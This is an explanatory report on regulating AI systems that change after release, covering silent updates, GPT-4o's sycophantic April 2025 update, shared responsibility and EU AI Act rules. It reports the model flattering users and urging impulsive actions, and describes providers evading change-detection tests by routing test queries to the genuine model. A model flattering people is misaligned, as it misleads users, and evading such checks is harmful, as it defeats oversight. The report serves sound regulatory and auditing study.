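# Regulating AI systems that change after release and have many responsible parties

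## How do AI systems change after release, and who shares responsibility for them?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that turns inputs, such as a question or an X-ray image, into outputs, such as an answer, a prediction or a recommendation. Most current systems are built around a model, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of numerical settings called weights. A developer adjusts the weights by training the model on data. Systems also have other parts. A chatbot, for example, has a system prompt (written instructions that the model receives before the user's message), filters that block some content, tools such as web search, and software that chooses which model handles each request.

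Safety law for ordinary goods mostly assumes a finished product with one maker. A laboratory tests a kettle, and the factory makes thousands of identical ones that don't change after sale. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out that some AI rules make the same assumptions, although companies often alter AI systems after customers have started to rely on them, and several companies may contribute to each system. Regulators therefore have to decide which changes matter, who should check them, and who is responsible for the result.

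### Five kinds of change

A provider, the party that supplies a model or system under its own name, can alter the weights by training the model further and replacing the old version. Other parties can alter them too. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) uses "downstream developer" for any actor that modifies someone else's foundation model, for example by fine-tuning it (further training, usually on a narrower set of data). A company that only hosts a model may store its weights at lower numerical precision, which Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, also count as a change to the model. Everyone except the party making a change depends on release notes and version names to learn about it. Some names refer to a snapshot, a version that stays fixed while it carries that identifier. Others are aliases that the provider can point at a new version. The Chinese company DeepSeek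 kept the name deepseek-chat in service for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

Someone can also change an AI system without changing its weights, by altering the parts around them. Abraham and Bucknall list system prompts, filters, document retrieval, tool access, routing and the amount of computation used for each answer. The provider, the host or the company that built the product can make these changes, which are the hardest for outsiders to see. Abraham and Bucknall left system prompts and routing out of their measurements because nobody outside the companies can inspect them. They call a change a silent update when it materially affects the behaviour users encounter and nobody discloses it publicly.

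A system may learn from use, and its users then change it, often without meaning to. This was still mostly hypothetical at the end of 2025, when Wilf-Townsend wrote that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. The closest examples were "memory" features, which carry information about a user from one session to the next, and frequently updated products such as the coding assistant Cursor, whose maker updated one of its models several times a day. Whether a provider could observe such learning would depend on where each user's copy ran.

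Performance can also get worse even if nobody changes the system. For example, if a hospital starts admitting different patients or replaces its scanners, a model trained on the old images may make more mistakes. This is one form of drift, which means any change in performance over time, whether caused by the inputs, the setting or the system itself. To detect it, someone has to compare recent data with the data the developer used to build the model, as Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) explain in *Update Opacity*. But the hospital usually holds the recent data, while the developer holds the older data.

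Finally, people use an unchanged system for a new purpose. Ferrario and Hatherley's examples include extending a medical tool to a different group of patients and letting software make a decision it previously only supported. The organisation using the system typically makes this change. It knows the use has changed but may not realise that the original tests don't cover the new use, and the provider may never hear of it.

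Users may also be told about a change without understanding it. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for cases where even expert users cannot work out why a system now gives a different output for the same input. The information they need may not exist, or may be in technical files they never see. Even when it is available, they may be unable to use it, as when a doctor in acute care has no time to read the update notes. Disclosing every small change would make this worse, because users would miss the important ones among the rest.

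### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One well-documented episode involved several of these changes at once in GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI. According to OpenAI's first notice on the episode, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The fullest account is OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, dated 2 May 2025. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since the model's launch.

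OpenAI began rolling out another update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

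The sycophancy came from training. OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that its changes, though each had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's earlier, simpler explanation, given on 29 April and quoted by a user on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

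Before its release, the update had generally good results on OpenAI's standard test sets and did well in a trial with a small number of users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The user trial could hardly make up for this, since its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to cause the problem. OpenAI did have a warning, because some human testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but it gave more weight to the positive trial results and launched the update.

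Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and said it would announce even small updates in future and explain their known limitations. The company wrote these commitments itself within days of the event, so the post-mortem is not evidence of how well they worked.

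The post-mortem also describes a change in ChatGPT's purpose that came from its users rather than its engineers. People had started to use it for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had not seen as much even a year before. Flattery that would only irritate someone using a spreadsheet assistant is more serious for someone in distress.

### The chain of parties

Responsibility for GPT-4o in ChatGPT was easy to assign. One company trained the model, wrote the system prompt and ran the app, so it could notice the problem and undo the change within days. Many AI products involve more parties. Suppose a software company builds a tool for summarising patients' notes using another company's model, rents access to that model through a cloud service, and sells the tool to a hospital, where doctors use it. The model developer, cloud provider, software company, hospital and doctors all shape what appears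 on the screen.

| Party | What it controls | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights and training | Its own test results and the model's known weaknesses | The tools, settings and purposes that customers add |
| Hosting service | Servers, numerical precision, its own filters, how long a version stays available | Which version it runs, and how | What happens to the people affected by the outputs |
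| System provider | System prompt, tools, interface, stated purpose | How the parts work together | What has changed inside the model |
| Deployer | Which staff use the system, on which cases, and with how much checking | Local conditions and results | Undisclosed updates and earlier test results |
| User | The request, and what to do with the answer | What the task requires | Faults that others found earlier in the chain |

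The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, attaches duties to some of these roles. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act mainly distinguishes between providers of general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task and be built into many different systems), providers of systems, and deployers, which are organisations that use an AI system in their work. A person who uses a chatbot privately is not a deployer, as Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) note in *Whose Risks Count?*. One company may hold several roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The people harmed may hold none, and earlier research that Allmendinger and colleagues review found that they are often third parties who never used the system.

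Hosting services can change how a model behaves and set their own dates for retiring it. Abraham and Bucknall found that, by default, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own programming interface does not apply, so customers of the two services get different behaviour from the same model. Anthropic retired its Claude 3 Haiku model from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September.

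The way a model reaches its customer also determines whether the provider can still alter it. In a March 2026 memo, US defence official Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could "alter the behavior of the model" during military operations. Two Anthropic executives responded in court declarations that the company cannot access, alter or shut down its models once deployed, and the government did not rebut them, according to MINT Research (2026). By contrast, the provider of a consumer chatbot can replace the model for everyone over a weekend.

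Long chains of responsible parties arise mostly with general-purpose AI. When a developer builds a system for a single task, it often works closely with the deployer, and both can foresee most of the harms the system might cause, according to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025). The developer of a general-purpose model is further removed from the eventual harm. *Regulating AI Agents* explains why making one end of the chain responsible for every risk would not help. Model providers cannot anticipate risks that arise only from a customer's combination of tools and settings, but some safeguards, such as preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data, work better in the model than in each product built on it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that users understand best how they will use a system but may be unaware of its known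 flaws, and that no single entity controls the whole chain.

### Why AI development is hard to regulate

The lawyer Matthew Scherer saw much of this coming before general-purpose models existed in their present form. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, compared AI with the great hazards of the twentieth century, such as nuclear plants and industrial pollution. Those needed large and visible sites, so regulators had little trouble finding out who was responsible and where. AI development, Scherer argued, has four features that take this advantage away:

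- It can be *discreet*, because writing code requires little physical infrastructure.
- It can be *diffuse*, with contributors to one component scattered across countries. On a single day in April 2015, nine people made nineteen changes to scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code, and two of them gave no location.
- It can be *discrete*, in the sense that strangers build the separate components at different times and without coordination.
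- It can be *opaque*. A car has about 30,000 parts, but mechanics and part makers understand how they interact, whereas the code inside a bought software component is often secret.

These features make it hard to check a system before release and to find the party at fault afterwards. Scherer added that designers cannot predict what a system that learns after release will experience, and a court might decide that this experience, not the design, caused the harm. The victim could then be left without compensation.

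Scherer nevertheless thought regulation possible. Courts had long ago worked out how to divide liability among the makers of a car's components, and legislators could require companies to publish more about their code. Large companies were also moving into the field; Google had paid $500 million for the British AI firm DeepMind in 2014. Scherer proposed a certification scheme in which the makers and operators of certified systems would face limited liability, and those of uncertified systems would be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault.

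Ten years later, discreetness looks like the weakest of the four points, at least for the largest models. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that generative AI needs so much computing power that major cloud companies now supply much of it. Those companies are easy to find. Discreteness has held up much better, and if anything it has become a bigger problem, because the separate components now keep changing after someone assembles them.

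### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Thompson (1980) used the term "the problem of many hands" to describe how hard it is to hold any one official morally responsible for a government decision when many officials contribute to it in many ways. Thompson rejected two common approaches, which assign responsibility to the hierarchy or to the group as a whole, and argued for judging individuals by what they caused and what they could have avoided.

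Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that a person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was one of its causes and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Each condition suggests an excuse that AI companies could use. A model provider might say it did not know how a customer would use the model, and a system provider might say it had to move to a new version because the host had withdrawn the old one. Thompson would reject some of these excuses. Ignorance does not excuse someone who ought to have known that mistakes of this kind were likely, so a company that builds a medical tool on an alias, knowing that the model behind it will change, has a weak claim to ignorance. Nor is it an excuse that somebody else would have done the same, because everyone involved could say that and nobody would be responsible.

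Computing adds its own difficulties, because developers may treat bugs as unavoidable, people may blame the machine, and a firm may own software without accepting liability for it. Nissenbaum wrote about these problems in 1994 and 1996. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* cites her among those who think that a narrow focus on liability, which chiefly concerns who must pay, misses something important. She emphasizes accountability, meaning that someone should have to answer for what happened.

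"Shared responsibility" can describe two different situations. In one, each party has a definite task, the means to do it, and an obligation to answer if it fails. Their tasks may overlap, and they may disagree about how much each is responsible for, but an injured person has somebody to turn to. In the other, every party does its own job, but a necessary task is assigned to no one. Suppose an update to the model underlying the hospital's summarising tool makes the tool omit drug allergies more often. The model provider had tested the new model in general, the system provider had tested the tool with the old model, and the hospital had trained its doctors on the tool as they first received it. Nobody had the job of testing the tool again after the update. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes how modular construction encourages this, because each party takes responsibility for the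 components it directly controls and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

Thompson proposes that an organisation name particular people in advance to oversee its structure and to change it, or recommend changes, when they see a fault coming. Everyone then knows whom to blame if they do not. These overseers have to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know an organisation best tend to depend on it. Thompson concedes the irony that this adds to the number of people who share responsibility. The proposal also seems harder to apply to AI than to a single organisation, where someone has the authority to appoint the overseers. A model provider and a hospital have no common superior and perhaps not even a contract with each other, so if the missing task is to be allocated between them, the law will often have to do it.

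### Three families of regulation

Under *product-safety regulation*, a product must meet set requirements before sale, and again after a large enough change. Before an electric kettle goes on sale, for example, its manufacturer must establish that it won't give its owner a shock. The AI Act requires providers to put high-risk systems through a similar procedure, called a conformity assessment. A system is high-risk if its purpose makes it sensitive for safety or for people's rights.

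*Post-market monitoring* is the systematic collection and review of data on how a product performs after release. After a drug goes on sale, for example, doctors and patients report side effects, and the manufacturer and the regulator look for patterns too rare to show up in trials. They may then change the warnings or withdraw the drug.

*Process-based regulation*, also called management-based regulation, requires a company to plan, run and document its own risk management. For example, a restaurant follows a food-safety plan and logs its refrigerator temperatures, and an inspector checks the log and the kitchen without tasting every dish. For AI, such rules would cover how a developer tests its models, decides whether to release them and responds when something goes wrong.

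## Can outsiders tell that a deployed model has changed?

A test of an AI system covers only the version tested. If a laboratory finds in March that a model refuses to help with making weapons, a company that uses the model in June can rely on that finding only if it still gets the March version. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, therefore split any statement that a system is safe into two claims. The first is that somebody tested a certain configuration and found it safe, and the second is that people who use the system under the same name today get that configuration. The test can't establish the second claim, however good it is.

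All three families of regulation depend on knowing when a deployed model has changed. A certificate covers the version that the assessor examined, and nobody can ask whether an update is a "substantial modification" in the legal sense without knowing that it happened. Someone who monitors a system after release has to know which version produced each failure, and an inspector who reads a company's risk assessment has to know which model it describes. In late December 2025, for example, reports emerged that xAI's chatbot Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings and US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI replaced it with.

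### The Silent Updates scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall measured how much nine model providers and seven hosting services disclose. The providers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. For each one, they answered 29 questions on topics including version names, change logs, retirement dates and safety tests. They used only public documents and ordinary access to each company's application programming interface (API), through which customers' software sends requests to a model. One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies again, so it is unclear how closely two independent raters would have agreed.

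The mean score was 16.4 out of a possible 37, and individual scores ran from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Some of the individual answers are more informative than the totals:

| What the provider does | Providers (out of 9) |
|---|---|
| Offers version names with a date or number | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can request | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 |
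| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1 |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the served system is the tested one | 0 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but they do not connect the results to what customers receive. Anthropic is the only one that names a tested snapshot, and it does so only partly. Its system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores among several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a cautious way to estimate danger, but that score may not describe the version on sale.

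An alias such as deepseek-chat, which pointed to ten releases in turn, stays the same when the model behind it changes. When DeepSeek released V2.5, which combined its general and coding models, it kept the names deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder so that customers' software would keep working, and pointed both to the new model. Anyone who tested deepseek-chat in May 2024, its first month, and cited the result a year later would have been describing a model that the name no longer pointed to. DeepSeek published notes on its releases, so a careful customer could have followed the changes, but the customer's software received each new model whether or not anyone had read the notes.

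Customers of OpenAI can request a dated snapshot of GPT-5, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but cannot find out whether it is the one that OpenAI tested. The system card gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", names for product lines that change over time, and does not state which snapshot produced the scores. OpenAI's usage policies also apply to the whole service, so an auditor cannot tell which rules governed the tested version.

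Chatbot model versions are even harder to identify. None of the seven providers that run both an API and a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. A regulator who finds a fault in a chatbot therefore cannot tell whether a hospital's software, which reaches the model through the provider's API, has the same fault.

Abraham and Bucknall measured only what outsiders can see, so none of this shows that the companies keep poor records. A provider could track every change internally and still score zero on the last line of the table.

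### What a hash can prove

Engineers have long used hashes to check whether a computer file has changed. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single weight in a model file changes its hash. If an auditor publishes the hash of the file they tested, anyone with a copy of a model file can check whether it is the same one.

Replicate, one of the seven hosting services, identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall treat this as evidence that other companies could do the same. It is good evidence that they could identify and keep stored models, but customers of a hosted service never have the model file, so they have to trust that the service ran the version whose hash it displays. A hash also covers only the data used to compute it. If a provider hashes only the weights, the hash will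 stay the same when someone rewrites the system prompt, tightens a filter or routes some requests to a smaller model.

OpenAI's API has offered a field called system_fingerprint that identifies the configuration behind each response. Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent the same request to six OpenAI model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026, and collected 69,600 fingerprints. Even the steadiest name, a snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common appeared in only 18.8% of responses. The field therefore can't identify a particular version of a model. But the varying fingerprints don't show that the model's answers changed, because OpenAI does not document exactly what the fingerprint covers, and a difference in servers might be enough to alter it. OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated.

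Hardware could provide stronger proof. With attestation, the provider runs the model in a protected area of a processor, which records the weights and settings as they load and signs each output with a key tied to that record. If the provider changes the weights or settings, the record changes. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a small Llama model this way on one Nvidia chip. With 64 requests at a time, the model produced about 3% less text per second than without attestation, and answers took 16% longer to begin.

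Speed is therefore not the main obstacle. The provider has to agree to take part, and Ristea and Mavroudis point out that AI services don't yet have the systems to manage the necessary keys. Any part that runs outside the protected area, such as a filter on another server, would presumably need its own proof.

### Detecting a change from the answers alone

Outsiders can compare a model's answers over time without the provider's help, but one changed answer doesn't prove that the model has changed, because answers vary even when the model stays the same. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the service normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, but even at zero the same request may get different answers, because servers process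 it together with other customers' requests and on different chips.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare large samples of answers instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts. They used 25, each of which asked the model to continue a short passage from Wikipedia.
2. Send each prompt about ten times and keep the answers as a reference. The reference can come from the same service at an earlier date. For an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, it can come from the tester's own copy.
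3. Send the same prompts to the service being checked and measure the distance between the two samples. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. If the average similarity is A within the reference, B within the new sample and C between the two, the distance is A + B − 2C. It will be close to zero if the model is the same.
4. Work out how large a distance chance alone would produce. One way is to shuffle all the answers together, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance, many times over. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, conclude that the models differ.

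At the 5% threshold, an unchanged model will set off a false alarm in one test out of twenty. This is tolerable for a single audit, but a test that ran every hour would raise about 438 false alarms a year. A stricter threshold would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real changes. Even at 5%, the method's median detection rate in simulations was 77% across alterations such as compressing the model to save memory. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one service) for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar each. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had released.

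Continuous monitoring has to be cheaper than this and raise fewer false alarms. Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to detect changes. They sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and compared the average log probabilities across neighbouring sets of 24 responses. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the difference was large and also at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

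They found 37 suspected changes across seven of the ten providers. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might have expected to be the most stable. They found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints. One of those endpoints was a dated GPT-4o snapshot that later returned 129 different fingerprints to Ristea and Mavroudis. The two studies cover different months, but together they suggest that the servers running a snapshot can vary a great deal while its answers stay much the same.

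The changes remain "suspected" because the providers did not confirm them. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to the researchers, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new server software. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI services, returned probabilities.

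In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes using only the text a service returns. They look for prompts where two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, but a tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, so it then returns only one. To find such prompts, they send random short inputs three times each and keep those that get different replies. They then sample five of these prompts three times a day.

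If two tokens are still equally likely, three draws will all give the same token one time in four, which causes a false alarm because the tie appears to have broken. To limit these false alarms, the researchers averaged over the five prompts and counted a change only if the replies had been steady for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four more. Over 23 days they found eight such changes on 53 endpoints. One matched a public record showing that on 29 January Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Even hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year, so expense is no longer a good reason not to monitor hosted models.

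These methods all work best when the provider isn't trying to hide anything. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test queries and send them to the genuine model, while giving other customers a cheaper one. It could also send only some requests to the cheaper model. When Cai and colleagues simulated a service that sent a fifth of its requests to a compressed model, the four-step test did no better than chance.

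Honest providers can also look suspicious. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services with the randomness turned off, and the answers never exactly matched those from the same models run on the researchers' own machines. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports results from Gao and colleagues' test on three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The test flagged one service's GPT-5 as different from the official model. Passing the test, however, does not certify a service, because according to the paper the result covers only the samples tested.

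Outside checks would be useful even if every provider honestly disclosed all it knew. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's responses. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues recount that the faults went undetected for weeks, even though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. A duty to announce changes would not have covered this change until somebody noticed it.

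### Does the change matter?

A statistical alarm shows that a model's answers have changed, but not whether they are worse. For example, the first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported a steep fall in GPT-4's ability to recognise prime numbers between the March and June 2023 snapshots. A reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 test numbers were prime. When the critics added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March snapshot almost always answered "prime" and the June snapshot almost always answered "composite", so a change in the default guess had looked like a loss of ability.

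The revised paper uses both primes and composites, and accuracy still falls from 84% to 51%. The two sides may disagree because they chose different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many are even or end in 5, whereas the critics excluded every number with a factor below 30. Both sides agree that the model's behaviour changed, and this alone can break a product that depends on the old behaviour.

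A regulator would want to know which behaviour had changed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers studied tendencies that matter for safety, such as refusing dangerous requests and accepting correction or shutdown. They altered models by known amounts to see how small a change their method could detect. One change affected only some of the tendencies, and a single overall score would have missed it.

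Companies that build products on a model can run checks of this kind for their own tasks. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that they treat a new model version like any other software component, with automatic tests that block the update if it falls below set standards. But a company can block an update only if the old version is still available under a fixed name.

### Three triggers for disclosure

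Abraham and Bucknall complain that AI rules refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without tying these words to clear thresholds of behaviour. They propose three triggers, each of which would start a different duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark results move beyond a threshold, refusals change significantly, or a new dangerous capability appears | Evaluate the model again in full, and possibly reconsider which company counts as its provider |
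| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | Someone changes a system prompt, filter, retrieval system, routing rule, tool, computing budget or tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

For the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the component trigger would have required OpenAI to disclose the system prompt that it changed on the Sunday night, but would not have covered the update itself, which altered the weights. The capability trigger might not have covered the update either, because the results on OpenAI's standard tests were good. The drift trigger would have been the most likely to cover it, since flattery affects the answers to many ordinary prompts. But that trigger would only have required OpenAI to revise its documentation, so people would still have received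 the flattering model.

The component trigger has no threshold, so it could produce a very long list of trivial changes. Ferrario and Hatherley would tell users only about changes large enough to affect how much they should rely on the system. The two ideas are compatible if auditors get the full log and users see only those larger changes. More importantly, Abraham and Bucknall leave the thresholds for capability and drift unsettled, although these would determine how often a provider had to repeat an expensive evaluation.

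Providers might also optimise for the test set. Once a company knows which prompts decide whether it must re-evaluate a model, it can keep the answers to those prompts steady while the model changes in other ways. Abraham and Bucknall accept this objection and suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders a private set, though they concede that neither would solve the problem completely. Ristea and Mavroudis would use both a private set of prompts and a public set that lets anyone repeat the check. If the public prompts show no change and the private ones do, the provider has probably adapted to the public set. The provider sees the private prompts when they reach its servers, so testers would have to replace them regularly and make them look like ordinary traffic.

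### Contracts that restrict testing

Outsiders may also need permission to test. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere's terms prohibit it explicitly, although Cohere earned the largest share of the scorecard points available to it. A company can therefore publish a lot about its models and still forbid outsiders to benchmark them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them, which might extend to benchmarking. Among the hosting services, Together AI bans "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

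It is less clear how often companies enforce such terms. Abraham and Bucknall give one case from July 2025, in which Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products. Press reports listed benchmarking among the concerns. Because the two companies are direct rivals, the case is weak evidence that a provider would act against a university. Still, a researcher whose work depends on access to a model may not want to risk losing it.

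Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. But a ban on commercial purposes might exclude paid auditors, who are among the people most likely to test models regularly. The notice should also come after the test, because a dishonest provider with advance notice would know whose requests to send to the genuine model.

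## When does an update count as a new product under EU law?

When an AI system changes, somebody has to decide whether the old safety assessment still applies. For high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, that depends on whether the change is a "substantial modification". A substantially modified system counts as new and has to go through another conformity assessment, while the provider can release any other update under the existing one.

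*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) examines how this rule might apply to ordinary updates. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include technology companies, regulators and universities. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series it belongs to. CERRE states that they are not responsible for the contents, but companies that frequently update their software would benefit from some of its recommendations.

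### The product-safety procedure

The AI Act follows the EU's general approach to product safety, which has four stages:

1. Legislators set requirements. Providers of high-risk AI systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, inform deployers, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. The provider completes a conformity assessment before sale, to establish that the system meets these requirements. For some products, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the work.
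3. The provider attaches the CE marking, a formal declaration that the system complies.
4. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules once the system is on sale, and can demand corrections. Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of global annual revenue, as Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, point out.

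A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs outside assessment under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III of the AI Act, which covers eight areas including education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example.

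Article 43 lets the provider of a hiring tool carry out the conformity assessment itself, without a notified body. So in practice, the provider will also be the first to judge whether one of its updates is a substantial modification.

### The test in Article 3(23)

Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if it meets all three of these conditions:

- Someone makes the change after the system has gone on the market or into use.
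- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Under the second condition, a planned change is never a substantial modification, whatever its effects. The provider must still keep the system compliant, so a planned update that broke a requirement would be unlawful, but it would not restart the assessment procedure.

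The word "affects" is the hardest part to apply. Schnurr's examples include retraining that alters a system's accuracy for different groups, and new functions that let a system use outside tools and act more autonomously. But Article 3(23) does not specify how large an effect must be or whether it must be harmful. On a literal reading, an update that made a hiring tool much more accurate could also count.

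Article 43(4) requires the new assessment and also contains an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, in the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. For example, a vendor might document that its tool will adjust its rankings according to recruiters' feedback, and that its accuracy will stay above a stated level. Schnurr adds that the changes have to stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. (The US Food and Drug Administration authorises comparable plans for medical devices.)

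This exemption adds less than it seems to, because the definition already excludes planned changes. It mainly confirms that a provider can plan for changes that no engineer makes by hand. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this kind of learning as automatic adaptation, so the exemption is a poor fit for a vendor that replaces one model with another. Under the same recital, a substantial modification leads to a new assessment because the modified system should be considered a new AI system. The recital gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

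### The Blue Guide and the Cyber Resilience Act

The idea that a modified product can count as a new one predates the AI Act. The Commission's "Blue Guide", a non-binding guide to EU product rules last revised in 2022, treats a modified product as new if three conditions hold: the modification alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the first risk assessment did not anticipate; it creates a different kind of hazard or makes the product riskier; and someone supplies the modified product or puts it into service.

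Under the Blue Guide, a change creates a new product only if it introduces a new hazard or raises the risk. The AI Act's definition of substantial modification mentions neither condition. If a company starts using a system for a new purpose that is no more dangerous than the old one, the product is still the same under the Blue Guide, but the change would be substantial under the AI Act's definition. The Blue Guide treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

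When a modified product needs a new assessment under the Blue Guide, the manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unchanged. This saves a lot of work if the modification is a new handle on a kettle. It would probably save less for an AI model, because retraining can alter almost any of the model's behaviour, and the provider may not know which old results still hold until it has repeated the tests.

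Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of hardware and software, a substantial modification must affect compliance or change the intended purpose, as in the AI Act. Unlike the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act does not exclude planned changes from its definition. However, the Commission's draft guidance introduces a similar idea by treating an update as substantial if it creates or increases risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. Under the guidance, companies should consider, for example, whether an update opens a new route for attackers or makes a known attack more likely. The guidance also works through examples of both substantial and routine updates.

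Schnurr recommends copying this method for AI, but not the thresholds, because the AI Act also covers matters such as bias and human oversight. A security engineer can often name the attack that an update makes possible, but the ways a retrained model might treat people differently are harder to list in advance.

### A hiring tool and five changes

Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed the tool for one purpose, which is to rank candidates for entry-level retail jobs against a defined competency profile. Either the retailer or the vendor then changes something. Schnurr concludes that reconfiguring the tool for promotions, along with new data and a new function, would probably be a substantial modification, and leaves the other four cases open. The remaining results in this table are readings of Article 3(23):

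| Change | Did the first assessment cover it? | Possible effect | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for promotions | No | A different purpose | Substantial |
| The retailer uses it for all advertised jobs | Not as the vendor described the purpose | A wider purpose of the same kind | Arguably substantial |
| The retailer retrains it on the last twelve months of applications | Yes, if the vendor planned for retraining | Slightly different results for some groups | Not substantial if planned |
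| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off | Probably, within the range the vendor tested | Different people on the shortlist | Usually not substantial |
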